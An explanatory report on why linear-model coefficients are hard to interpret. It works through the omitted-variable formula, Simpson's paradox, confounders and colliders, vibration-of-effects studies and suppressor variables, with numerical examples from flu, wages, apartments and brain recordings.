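# How variable selection, preprocessing and feature engineering affect the interpretability of linear models

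## What a linear model is and what it means to understand one

A linear model is a formula that predicts an outcome by multiplying each of several inputs by a fixed number and adding up the products. Banks use linear models to score loan applicants, epidemiologists use them to relate disease to habits, and economists use them to relate wages to schooling. More flexible methods, such as neural networks, often predict better, but many people still prefer a linear model because they believe they can tell from its numbers which inputs matter. Whether they are right depends on what the numbers mean, and that meaning is narrower than it first appears.

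For d inputs, the prediction ŷ is

ŷ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Each x is an input (a "feature" in machine learning), which is one column of numbers that someone measured or computed from measurements. Each w is a weight, which statisticians call a coefficient. The constant w₀, the intercept, shifts every prediction by the same amount.

A small real example comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, who wanted to know how well lay people can follow a model's working. They fitted a linear model to the prices of apartments sold on the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015, and rounded the weights for readability:

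price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, the formula gives 350,000 + 750,000 − 260,000 = 840,000 dollars. The apartment sold for 849,000.

### What a weight means

Put a second bathroom into the formula, leave the 750 square feet alone, and the prediction rises by 350,000 dollars. It would rise by the same amount for an apartment of any size, because every other term cancels:

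ŷ(x₁ + 1, x₂) − ŷ(x₁, x₂) = w₁

A weight is therefore the change in the prediction per unit of its input, with the other inputs held fixed. Both the "per unit" and the "held fixed" parts of this definition are easy to misread.

Because a weight is expressed per unit, its size depends on the unit of measurement. The weight on bathrooms is 350 times the weight on square feet, yet floor area makes a larger difference to the predictions. The ten apartments that participants saw in training had one or two bathrooms, a difference worth $350,000 in the formula. Their floor areas ranged from 540 to 1,990 square feet, a difference worth $1.45 million.

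"With the other inputs held fixed" covers only the inputs in the model. The number of bedrooms is not one of them, so the 350,000 dollars compares apartments of equal floor area that may have different numbers of bedrooms. Holding the other inputs fixed is also an operation on the formula that may be impossible in the world. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial from the makers of the software library scikit-learn, uses a linear model to predict the wages of workers in a 1985 American survey from their schooling, experience, age and several other inputs. The weight on age is negative, although a plot of wages against age shows wages rising. The tutorial explains that the plot shows marginal dependence, where the other inputs vary along with age, while the weight shows conditional dependence, where they are held fixed. This explanation is correct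 but incomplete. In each of the five rows of data that the tutorial prints, experience equals age minus years of schooling minus six, so nobody in those rows could grow a year older while schooling and experience stayed the same. The weight on age therefore describes the formula correctly but does not describe a change that could happen to a person.

### Fitting the weights

Ordinary least squares, the standard method, picks the weights that make the sum of squared differences between the predictions and the actual outcomes as small as possible. The solution has a compact form when the analyst has first rescaled the outcome and every input to mean zero and variance one:

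ŵ = C⁻¹R

Here C is the table of correlations among the inputs, and R lists the correlation of each input with the outcome. Inverting C mixes its entries, so each weight generally depends on every input in the model. This is easy to miss because each weight is paired with one input.

Two common variants add a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and its solution is ŵ = (C + αI)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix and α is the strength of the penalty. The analyst chooses α, usually by checking which value predicts best on data kept out of the fit. A larger α shrinks the weights as a group. The lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. The slope of a squared penalty falls towards zero as a weight nears zero, while the slope of an absolute penalty stays the same size, so the lasso sets some weights to exactly zero and drops their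 inputs from the model.

Logistic regression extends the weighted sum to yes-or-no outcomes by setting it equal to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. Each one-unit increase in an input with a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, whatever the starting probability. But doubling the odds raises a probability of 50% to about 67% and a probability of 1% to only about 2%, so no single number describes the input's effect on the probability.

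Interpreting weights takes the same care when the outcome is transformed, and experts make mistakes here too. The scikit-learn tutorial gives its weights in dollars per hour, but its model fits the base-10 logarithm of the wage. The weight of 0.055 on years of schooling therefore means that each extra year multiplies the predicted wage by about 1.13, not that it adds 5.5 cents per hour.

### Why people call these models interpretable

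Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, trace linear models' reputation for interpretability to their additive structure. Each input has one weight, whose sign seems to give the direction of the input's contribution and whose size seems to give the amount. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection authority, gives linear regression, ridge and lasso a "high level of interpretability" in *Annexe 2* of its guidance on explaining automated decisions. It cautions that linear regression can become less interpretable as the number of inputs grows, and it rates logistic regression a step lower because of its transform. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-scoring company FICO cited interpretability as a reason for building its models with logistic regression.

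Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested part of this reputation on 1,250 people recruited online. Most participants saw either the two-input apartment model or an eight-input version, with or without its weights; a comparison group had no model. The researchers chose typical apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so that only the presentation differed. People who saw two weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict, while those who saw eight were on average the worst, behind even people who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 new participants gave the same pattern.

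Visible weights did not help people catch the model's mistakes either. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the model gives an absurdly high price. Participants who could see the weight of 350,000 dollars per bathroom stayed closer to that price than those who could not. Information overload is the likely cause, because the gap nearly disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out the odd apartments. The participants were lay people with a few minutes' training, and a practised analyst would presumably do better, but a person who sees every weight can still understand the model less well than someone who sees none.

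To keep the two versions alike, the researchers fixed the intercept and the weights on bathrooms and floor area before fitting the weights on the six extra inputs. Fitting all the inputs together by least squares could have changed all three of those values.

### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist then at the University of California, San Diego, wrote his paper to criticize the habit of calling a model interpretable without saying in what sense. He distinguishes transparency, meaning some understanding of how a model works, from after-the-fact explanations of its predictions. He then divides transparency into three kinds.

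A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once, meaning that, given the inputs and weights, they can step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand how the training procedure arrives at a model and can prove that it will reach a unique solution, even for data they have not yet seen.

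The apartment formula with two inputs meets all three criteria. Lipton argues that the linear models people use in practice often do not. A model with too many inputs is no longer simulatable. He concedes that what counts as a reasonable time is a matter of judgement, but human capacity is so limited that the judgement can vary by only a few orders of magnitude. A linear model with enough inputs is less transparent in this sense than a compact neural network. His earlier KDnuggets essay, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, considers a model with a million inputs, as can happen in genomics, where the evidence for a prediction may be spread across all of them. Naming only the few largest weights would then misdescribe how the model made its prediction. People find the lasso attractive because a model with most of its weights at zero is quicker to work through.

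A linear model is no longer decomposable when its inputs are hard to understand. A weight of 0.3 has a plain meaning when the input is blood pressure, but not when it is the ninth component of a dimensionality reduction. Lipton argues that this is common because linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to approach the accuracy of deep networks, which can work on raw or lightly processed data. He supports this claim with one clinical study of his own. In the KDnuggets essay, he wrote that the choice may be between simple models with uninterpretable features and uninterpretable models with simple features.

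Algorithmic transparency is therefore the only sense in which linear models have a clear advantage, and even there Lipton's statement needs a qualification. Least squares has a unique solution only if no input is an exact weighted sum of the others. If the rule about age, schooling and experience held for every worker in the wage survey, infinitely many sets of weights would give identical predictions, some with a positive weight on age and some with a negative one. A ridge penalty restores a unique solution, but the choice among weights that fit equally well then depends on the penalty rather than the data.

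The subject of this report comes from a remark in Lipton's discussion of decomposability. He writes that the weights of a linear model may seem intuitive, but they "can be fragile with respect to feature selection and pre-processing". He supports this with one hypothetical example, about flu risk and vaccination, and no measurements. The example covers only feature selection, so the claim about preprocessing has no illustration. The version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2018 keeps the sentence and the example and adds no data on the point. The remark may still be right, but the paper doesn't indicate how large the effect is or when to expect it.

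Later work adopted the three senses. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) used them as levels of transparency and kept Lipton's condition that decomposability requires readily interpretable inputs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, 2026), a benchmark of interpretable methods, still sorts models by them. It counts linear models as decomposable because the size and sign of each weight "directly indicate contribution", which is close to the assumption Lipton had set out to question.

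### Three uses of the weights

Lipton's three senses are all about understanding the model. People who read weights usually hope to learn about something besides the model, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish their purposes.

Someone who wants to know how this particular model computes its predictions can get a complete answer from the weights, even when a prediction is badly wrong. One apartment in the experiment had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The model predicted a price of $1.19 million, but the apartment sold for $649,000. Anyone with the weights can see that the second bathroom added $350,000 to the prediction, and that it would have added the same amount if the apartment had four bedrooms.

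A scientist more often wants to know how the inputs relate to the outcome in the data, which requires more of the weights. Sharma and colleagues, who write for physicists, set two conditions. The weights should be nearly the same when one fits the model to another sample from the same source, and they should make physical sense, so that inputs that measure almost the same thing do not get large weights of opposite sign. A model can predict well without meeting either condition. An older worry is that the formula may not describe the data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) revisits the statistician's complaint about journal articles that drew conclusions from the statistical significance of coefficients without knowing whether the model fitted.

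A doctor or a minister wants to know what would happen if somebody changed an input, which is a causal question. Lipton retells a case from medicine in which a model of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This accurately reflected the data, since the asthmatic patients did die less often, but they did so because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the pattern. The wage tutorial gives a milder example. Schooling may partly stand in for unmeasured aptitude, so a subsidy for university places could raise wages by less than the weight on schooling suggests.

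If an analyst adds an input and refits a linear model, its weights may change. This is not a problem for someone who only wants to know how the model computes its predictions, because each version's weights accurately describe its own arithmetic. It becomes a problem when two formulas predict about equally well but have different weights, and someone wants to treat one of them as a finding about the data or as a guide to action.

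How much do weights change in practice when an analyst adds an input, drops one, or prepares it differently? Why do linear models need engineered inputs to perform as well as flexible models, if the engineering makes them lose the interpretability people chose them for? When the weights do change, is it because we have not understood the model, or because the model does not match the world?

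## How a coefficient changes when inputs are added or left out

For ordinary least squares, a few lines of algebra show exactly how much a weight changes when an analyst adds or drops another input, and when the weight will switch sign.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose an analyst predicts an outcome y from two inputs, x and z, and least squares gives

y = a + bx + cz + e

where e is the remaining error. A second analyst has no data on z and fits a shorter model with x alone. To find the weight she will get, fit one more line, which predicts the missing input from the included one:

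z = p + dx + u

Here d is the slope of z on x, and u is the part of z that x does not predict. Substituting this line into the first equation gives

y = (a + cp) + (b + cd)x + (cu + e)

Least squares always leaves an error that has zero correlation with every input in the fit. Both e and u therefore have zero correlation with x, so the last bracket is exactly the error that least squares would leave in a model with x alone. The weight on x in that model is

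short weight = b + cd

In words, the short weight equals the long weight plus the weight of the omitted input times its slope on the included one.

Economists call the extra term cd "omitted-variable bias", which presupposes that the long weight is the one they want. The algebra doesn't depend on that assumption and holds in any dataset, however the data arose. The weight stays the same only if c or d is zero, and it changes sign if cd is larger in magnitude than b and has the opposite sign. When several inputs are missing, each contributes its own product, and these can cancel, so adding just one of two missing inputs can move a weight further from its value in the full model.

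The formula does not hold exactly for logistic regression, where weights can change even when the omitted input is uncorrelated with the included one. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 50% to 80% in one group of patients and from 20% to 50% in another group of the same size, with half of each group treated. The odds quadruple in both groups, so a model that includes the group as an input gives treatment a weight of log 4, or 1.39. Averaged over both groups, treatment raises the chance of recovery from 35% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by about 3.4, so a model that omits the group gives treatment a weight of 1.24. Least squares would give treatment a weight of 30 percentage points with or without the group as an input.

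### The flu example with numbers

In Lipton's example of a fragile weight, vaccination may be positively or negatively associated with flu risk, depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. The following figures are invented and include only old age of those three inputs.

| Group | People | Flu cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, vaccinated | 800 | 80 | 10% |
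| Old, unvaccinated | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Young, vaccinated | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Young, unvaccinated | 800 | 32 | 4% |

In both age groups, vaccinated people caught flu at half the rate of unvaccinated people. But overall, 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people caught flu, compared with 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated people. In a linear model with vaccination as its only input, the coefficient for vaccination is therefore +1.2 percentage points.

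With an indicator for old age in the model, the weight on vaccination becomes −6 points. This is midway between the difference among the old (−10) and the difference among the young (−2). The weight on old age is +12. Of the vaccinated people 80% are old, against 20% of the unvaccinated, so the slope of old age on vaccination is 0.6. The formula then recovers the short weight:

−6 + 12 × 0.6 = 1.2

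Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Simpson's own example, described in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, was milder. Half of the treated patients died, as did half of the untreated patients, so treatment and death had zero correlation. But the sexes differed in their death rates (56% and 40%) and in how often they received the treatment. When sex is added to the model, the least-squares solution calculated from the three correlations gives treatment a standardised weight of about −0.04 instead of zero.

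Both flu weights are correct, but they have different uses. The weight of +1.2 is right for forecasting from vaccination records alone. A vaccinated patient has an expected risk of 8.4%, compared with 7.2% for an unvaccinated patient, because the vaccinated patient is probably old. A health minister who wants to know what vaccination does needs the weight of −6, provided that age is the only thing that affects both vaccination and flu. In that case, the overall risk would be 6% if everybody were vaccinated and 12% if nobody were.

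More data would not bring the two numbers closer. In a sample of 2,000, the weight of +1.2 has a standard error of about 1.2, so an analyst without data on age might attribute it to chance. With 200,000 people in the same proportions, the standard error shrinks to 0.12. The analyst would then rightly be confident that the weight is positive, but she would be mistaken if she took it as the vaccine's effect.

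The model with age predicts an impossible flu risk of −1.2% for a young vaccinated person, because it subtracts 6 points for vaccination at any age. Adding a third input that marks people who are both old and vaccinated lets the model match all four risks exactly. The weight on vaccination then becomes −2, which is the difference in risk between vaccinated and unvaccinated young people. Across the three models, all fitted to the same 2,000 people, the weight on vaccination is +1.2, −6 and −2.

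### What remains of an input when others are in the model

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem describes what a weight measures in a model with many inputs. If we predict one input from all the others by least squares and subtract the prediction from its actual value, the slope of the outcome on the remainder equals that input's weight in the full model.

In the flu data, the vaccination value predicted from age is 0.8 for an old person and 0.2 for a young one. The remainder is 0.2 for vaccinated old people and −0.8 for unvaccinated old people. For young people, it is 0.8 if vaccinated and −0.2 if not. The slope of flu on these remainders is −6 points, the same as the vaccine's weight in the model that includes age. Each person counts towards the slope in proportion to their squared remainder, so the 400 people whose vaccination status was unusual for their age group account for 80% of the variation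 that determines the weight, though they are only 20% of the sample.

The theorem also explains why a weight can change meaning while its label stays the same. In the apartment model, the weight on bathrooms applies to the difference between an apartment's actual number of bathrooms and the number expected from its floor area. If an analyst added bedrooms to the model, the expected number would depend on both floor area and bedrooms, but the weight would still be labeled "bathrooms".

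In *Examining the robustness of observational associations to model, measurement and sampling uncertainty*, Klau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) estimated the association between thigh circumference and death in thousands of models with different inputs. The estimates fell into two clusters, one from models that included body mass index and one from models that didn't. When body mass index is included, the coefficient for thigh circumference compares people whose thighs are thick or thin for their build. Without it, much of the comparison is between heavier and lighter people.

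### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether an extra input helps depends on what the analyst wants to know and on which variables cause which, so the flu example doesn't mean she should include everything she can measure.

A confounder influences both the input of interest and the outcome. Age is a confounder in the flu data, and if the model leaves it out, the vaccine's coefficient includes illness that is due to old age. An analyst who wants to estimate the effect of the vaccine should include age.

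A mediator lies on the path from an input to the outcome, so including it removes part of the effect from the input's coefficient. Lipton points out in a KDnuggets essay that we would expect sugar intake to have a positive coefficient in a model of diabetes, but that the weight shifts to blood glucose once glucose is also an input. If sugar does harm partly by raising blood glucose, comparing people with equal glucose leaves out that part of the harm. The small coefficient on sugar would be accurate for that comparison, but a doctor who used it to tell patients that sugar was safe would be misreading it.

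A collider is a common effect of two other variables, and including it can create an association between them from nothing. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which blood glucose plays this part. A patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, although the doctor asked for an empty stomach. The glucose reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

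where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. What the patients ate has nothing to do with whether they have diabetes, so a linear model that predicts diabetes from carbohydrate alone gives it a weight of zero. With glucose in the model as well, the variances that Martin and Haufe specify imply a weight of −0.0067 on carbohydrate. At a given glucose reading, 50 extra units of carbohydrate lower the predicted probability of diabetes by about 34 percentage points. This is reasonable as a prediction, since a large breakfast accounts for a high reading that would otherwise point to diabetes. As advice about breakfast it is absurd. Martin and Haufe found the same negative sign with Shapley values, which average an input's contribution to the prediction over different sets of other inputs. (Carbohydrate is also a suppressor variable here, which is the subject of the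 next section.)

The omitted-variable formula also applies here. Glucose has a weight of 0.0168 and rises by 0.4 per unit of carbohydrate, so carbohydrate's weight in the short model is −0.0067 + 0.0168 × 0.4 = 0. Zero is the correct causal effect, so the long model's weight of −0.0067 is wrong as a causal estimate. Choosing between the models by accuracy would still favor the long one, because the two inputs together explain about two-thirds of the variance in diabetes, while carbohydrate alone explains none.

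*Which Covariates to Adjust for?* (Ghosh and Rothenhäusler, 2025) simulates two situations, each with a treatment, an outcome and two other variables that an analyst could include. When both variables were confounders, a model with only the first gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect in none of the simulated datasets, while a model with both did so in 95.8% of them. When the second variable was instead a collider, the intervals contained the true effect in 94.5% of the datasets with only the first variable included and in none with both. The collider came before the treatment, so the common rule of including only variables that precede the treatment would not have excluded it.

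An analyst generally cannot tell from the data alone which situation applies. Ghosh and Rothenhäusler cite the dispute over digital media and teenagers' well-being, where a reanalysis of more than 355,000 adolescents produced estimates ranging from harmful to nearly zero, depending partly on which inputs were adjusted for. One disagreement was whether school grades and enjoyment of school come before or after media use. Ghosh and Rothenhäusler propose reweighting the sample towards a population in which adjusting for any of the rival sets of inputs gives the same average effect. The resulting interval is valid if at least one of the sets is right, but it applies to the reweighted population, not the original one.

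### The "Table 2 fallacy"

Even if the analyst chooses exactly the inputs that isolate the effect of vaccination, her table of results will still list a weight for every input, and readers will tend to read each one as an effect. According to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, the epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised the name "Table 2 fallacy" for this mistake in 2013. The name refers to the second table of a medical paper, where such weights often appear.

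In the flu model, the weight of −6 on vaccination is the effect of the vaccine, assuming age is the only confounder. The weight of +12 on old age is the effect of being old at a fixed vaccination status. Being old also makes people more likely to get vaccinated, which lowers their risk by 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 points, so the total effect of being old is 12 − 3.6 = 8.4 points. This matches the difference between the flu risks of old people (12%) and young people (3.6%). Because age confounds the effect of vaccination and vaccination mediates the effect of age, no single choice of inputs gives the total effect of both.

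For this reason, *Reflection on modern methods* advises that estimating the effect of a different input generally requires a different model. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* goes further, recommending that researchers treat the weights on confounders as having no useful meaning. That seems too strong for the flu data, where the 12 points are an intelligible comparison of old and young people with the same vaccination status. The advice is safer for real data, where an unmeasured factor such as frailty may affect both vaccination and flu and make vaccination a collider.

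The fallacy matters for any list of inputs ranked by weight. Even a reader who knows that the model suits only one question may be tempted to use each row of the list to answer a separate question.

### How much weights vary in practice

The economist Edward Leamer proposed extreme-bounds analysis in 1983. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes it as a summary of the uncertainty in a coefficient that comes from not knowing which inputs belong in the regression. The analyst refits the model with many combinations of the doubtful inputs and records the highest and lowest values of the coefficient of interest. If these bounds lie on opposite sides of zero, the result is fragile. In 1992 Ross Levine and David Renelt applied the method to regressions that explain why some countries' economies grow faster than others, and found that almost all of the published findings were fragile.

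In 1997, Xavier Sala-i-Martin objected that hardly any variable could pass Levine and Renelt's test, since a single odd regression among thousands is enough to fail it. He ran nearly two million regressions of economic growth and looked at the whole distribution of each coefficient instead of its extremes. For 22 of his 59 variables, at least 95% of the distribution lay on one side of zero. He found far more variables robust than Levine and Renelt did, in large part because he defined fragility differently.

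Epidemiologists later took up the same idea under the name "vibration of effects". Patel, Burford and Ioannidis (2015), in *Assessment of vibration of effects due to model specification*, examined how 417 clinical, environmental and physiological variables relate to death from any cause, using a large American health survey. They used Cox models, in which the logarithm of the death rate is a baseline plus a weighted sum of the inputs. Every model included age and sex. They fitted models for each variable with every possible combination of 13 other inputs, which gave 2¹³ = 8,192 models per variable and about 3.4 million in total.

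For 31% of the variables, the 1st and 99th percentiles of the estimates had opposite signs. One of these was α-tocopherol, a form of vitamin E, which was associated with a higher risk of death in some models and a lower risk in others. Patel and colleagues called this a Janus effect, after the Roman god with two faces. The criterion doesn't require statistical significance, and a small change in the estimate can reverse the sign of a coefficient close to zero.

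Klau and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2015 study, compared the variation from the choice of inputs with the variation from refitting one model to random halves of the sample. For three of the four variables they present in detail (diabetes, heart disease and thigh circumference), the estimates varied more across the random halves, and every choice of inputs gave a statistically significant result. They then simulated samples of up to 200,000 people with the same correlations. In the largest samples, the variation from sampling almost disappeared, while the variation from the choice of inputs shrank but remained. For those three variables, the hazard ratio (the factor by which the death rate changes) was still more than 10% higher at the 99th percentile than at the 1st. The estimates for these variables no longer changed sign, but those for HDL cholesterol still did. The omitted-variable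 formula would lead one to expect the remaining variation, since cd does not shrink as the sample grows.

A less restricted search produces more reversals. Tierney, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging vibration of effects analysis for robust discovery*, tested 39 associations between indicators of cardiovascular health and factors such as diet, exercise and smoking. They fitted 10,000 models per association, each with up to 20 inputs drawn from about 300. They classed 26 of the 39 associations as highly dependent on the choice of inputs, and 30 had at least one statistically significant estimate in each direction. However, it is not hard to find one of each among 10,000 models, and some of the models make strange comparisons. Models of LDL cholesterol tended to give sugar a positive weight when they included total carbohydrate. Sugar is a carbohydrate, so the weight in those models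 reflects eating more sugar and less starch, while in the others it may simply reflect eating more.

Bashir, Woolf and colleagues (2025), in *Periodontitis and Systemic Disease*, used the same American survey to ask whether gum disease is associated with heart disease and poorer memory. They kept age and sex in every model and tried all 393,216 combinations of the remaining inputs. The odds ratio between severe gum disease and cardiovascular disease ranged from 0.81 to 1.51. In the least-squares models of scores on a 40-point cognitive test, the weight of severe gum disease ranged from −1.56 to 0.50.

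None of the odds ratios for severe gum disease was statistically significant, and fewer than 0.1% of the weights on the cognitive test were. One set of inputs gave a weight of 0.11 with a confidence interval from −1.32 to 1.54, and another gave −0.36 with an interval from −1.78 to 1.05. Both intervals include zero, so the change of sign means little. The change for moderate gum disease is more informative, because its association with cardiovascular disease was typically positive in models without smoking and alcohol and negative in models with them. Smoking plausibly damages both gums and arteries, so a careful researcher would include it as a confounder.

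Another part of the variation in this study came from missing data, not from holding different inputs fixed. The study fitted each model only to people with no missing values for its inputs, so models with different inputs were also fitted to different people. The omitted-variable formula compares two fits to the same rows of data, so it cannot account for changes that come from losing rows.

### When the spread mixes different questions

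All of these studies count every combination of inputs equally. If some combinations include a mediator and others do not, their weights differ partly because they estimate different effects, so it is misleading to call all of that spread uncertainty. In *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, the sociologist Okubo (2026) proposes a way to separate uncertainty from differences in the effect being estimated. The analyst draws several candidate causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and works out which sets of inputs would isolate the effect if each graph were true. The analyst then compares the estimates within each graph and between graphs.

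In Okubo's reanalysis of a job-training programme, the programme's estimated effect on earnings ranged from about −$8,500 to +$1,700 across all combinations of inputs. The sign reversals came from models that left out participants' earlier earnings, and Okubo could find no causal justification in the literature for leaving them out. Estimates based on causal graphs that treat earlier earnings as a confounder were near +$1,000, and results from an experiment were compatible with those graphs. A reader who saw only the full range would have concluded that the data could not settle whether the programme helped.

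The filtering did not strengthen the support for another claim, that hurricanes with female names kill more people. An earlier analysis had judged this claim fragile, and Okubo found the effect weak and rarely significant under every candidate graph.

The wage premium for union members is harder to settle. One in five of the pooled estimates was negative, and the average estimate was 1.05 times its total standard error, below the conventional threshold of 2. Yet the premium was positive and statistically significant under each of six candidate causal graphs. The graphs differed in whether occupation and industry affect who joins a union, which makes them confounders, or joining a union affects where people work, which makes them mediators.

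The method depends on which graphs the analyst is willing to draw, and researchers disagree about how far to narrow the choice. Okubo describes an exchange in which Katrin Auspurg applied explicit rules to 92,160 models from Ganslmeier and Vlandas and found that only 1,152 were justified. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that what counts as justified is disputed. Their study of four topics in political science found that the choice of sample and outcome measure changed the estimates more than the choice of inputs did.

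In the seventh graph of Okubo's union example, occupation affects who joins a union, and joining then changes occupation. If that graph is right, no set of inputs in the data gives the full union premium, because leaving occupation out omits a confounder and including it removes part of the effect of joining.

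## Why an input unrelated to the outcome can receive a large weight

In the breakfast example, carbohydrate is what statisticians call a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the outcome by itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Definitions vary, and Martin and Haufe note that some contradict each other. Carbohydrate can be a suppressor because glucose is a collider, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with rounder numbers.

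### The two-input case

An electrode on the scalp records a brain signal s plus electrical noise n from the heart. A second electrode records only the noise:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Signal and noise are independent, and each has variance 1. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves exactly s, so the least-squares model of the signal has weights of 1 and −1 and an R² of 1. The second reading is uncorrelated with the signal and would explain none of its variance alone, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the weight on the first.

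If the analyst drops x₂, the best weight on x₁ and R² both fall to 0.5. Half the variance of x₁ is noise, so when the first electrode reads 2, the best guess at the signal is 1. The slope of x₂ on x₁ is 0.5, so the omitted-variable formula also gives a weight on x₁ without x₂ of 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5.

The weight of −1 is correct. When x₁ is 2, the signal is 2 if x₂ is 0 and 1 if x₂ is 1. A less accurate recording of the noise gets a weight closer to zero. If the second electrode adds an independent error of variance 1, the weights become 2/3 and −1/3, and R² is 2/3.

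*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses this case to warn neuroscientists against reading a model's weights as a map of the brain. In its second example, two brain states differ in x₁ but not in x₂. The correlation with the brain state is 0.83 for x₁ and 0.04 for x₂. The best weighted sum of the two has a correlation of 0.92 and gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁.

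The factor of two is partly due to the units, because x₂ varies much less than x₁ in this example. When both inputs are rescaled to variance one, the weight on x₂ is only 0.43 times the weight on x₁. In any model with two inputs, one of them a pure suppressor, this ratio equals the absolute value of their correlation, so the suppressor's rescaled weight can never exceed the other input's.

That reassurance does not hold with a third input. Suppose two electrodes each record s + n plus an independent error of variance 1, and a third records only n. The best weights are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. The standardised weights are 0.58, 0.58 and −0.67, so an analyst who ranked the inputs by the size of these weights would put the third electrode first, even though it records no signal.

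A suppressor can be an earlier measurement from the same sensor. Haufe and colleagues also describe a classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus from activity before and after it. The classifier needs the change in activity, so it subtracts the earlier activity from the later. This puts a large weight on the earlier activity, even though it was recorded before there was any response to detect.

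### Filters and activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues contrast two users of brain recordings. An engineer building a device for paralysed patients wants to extract a mental state from the recordings as accurately as possible. A surgeon wants to know which tissue takes part in a function, to avoid cutting it. The engineer can use the weights, which form what Haufe and colleagues call an extraction filter. This filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and you can't tell from a single weight which of the two it contributes to. The surgeon instead needs an activation pattern, which lists how strongly the signal appears in each input.

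For a linear model with one output, a short formula turns the filter into a pattern:

pattern = (covariance matrix of the inputs × weights) ÷ variance of the output

In the two-input case, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The entry for x₁ is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the entry for x₂ is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The output is s, which has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), meaning that the signal appears only in the first electrode.

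To test the method, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors in a square grid. A weak signal appeared in two corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in one of those corners and in a third. They fitted logistic regressions to the data. The correlation between the weights and the true map of the signal was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. The correlation between the patterns and the true map was between 0.96 and 0.99. In every repetition, the models put large weights on the corner that contained only the distractor, so these misleading weights would have passed a significance test.

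The correct answer isn't known for real recordings, but the results can be checked against physics. Haufe and colleagues separated a resting person's brain waves into components and looked for the single electrical source that best explained each one. The best source correlated closely with the patterns (0.96 to 0.98) but poorly with the filters (0.27 to 0.56).

The method is still in use. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) applied it to magnetic recordings from 28 people choosing between familiar and new options. They interpreted only the size of each entry, because they considered the signs too dependent on class labels, penalties and correlations between brain sources.

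### When the pattern misleads

The formula returns a pattern for any linear model, but the pattern can be read as a map of the signal only if the inputs are weighted sums of underlying sources plus noise, and this noise is uncorrelated with the model's output. The model must also have isolated the right signal, which a penalty can prevent. In the two-input case, a ridge penalty that adds 1 to each variance in the covariance matrix changes the weights to 0.4 and −0.2. The output now contains some leftover noise, and the suppressor's pattern entry grows even though its weight shrinks. The pattern becomes (3, 1), which would mean that the second electrode picks up a third as much signal as the first.

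When a model is fitted by least squares without a penalty, its error is uncorrelated with every input, so each input's covariance with the model's output equals its covariance with the outcome. The pattern is the list of these covariances divided by a common factor. Adding or dropping other inputs changes that factor but not the signs or ratios, so the pattern can't change the way the flu vaccine's weight did when it went from +1.2 to −6.

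Pattern entries have this immunity because they ignore the other inputs, but that can also make them misleading. In the flu model with vaccination and old age, both pattern entries are positive, in a ratio of one to seven. The positive entry for vaccination is as misleading about the vaccine's effect as the weight of +1.2 from the model without age.

Martin and Haufe also point out that some inputs are informative only in combination. If two inputs each take the values 1 and −1 at random and the outcome is their product, neither input alone is related to the outcome, but together they determine it. Any measure computed on one input at a time is therefore zero for both.

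### Why better training does not help

It would be natural to blame the suppressor's weight on a small sample or a bad fit. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show that it is neither. They consider two equally common classes that differ only in x₁. Both inputs contain normally distributed noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The classifier with the lowest possible error rate is linear, and its weights are in the proportion

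1 : −c × s₁/s₂

The second weight is zero only if the noise in the two inputs is uncorrelated. Otherwise, a classifier that ignored x₂ would make more mistakes than the best possible classifier. More data would only bring the fitted weights closer to these values.

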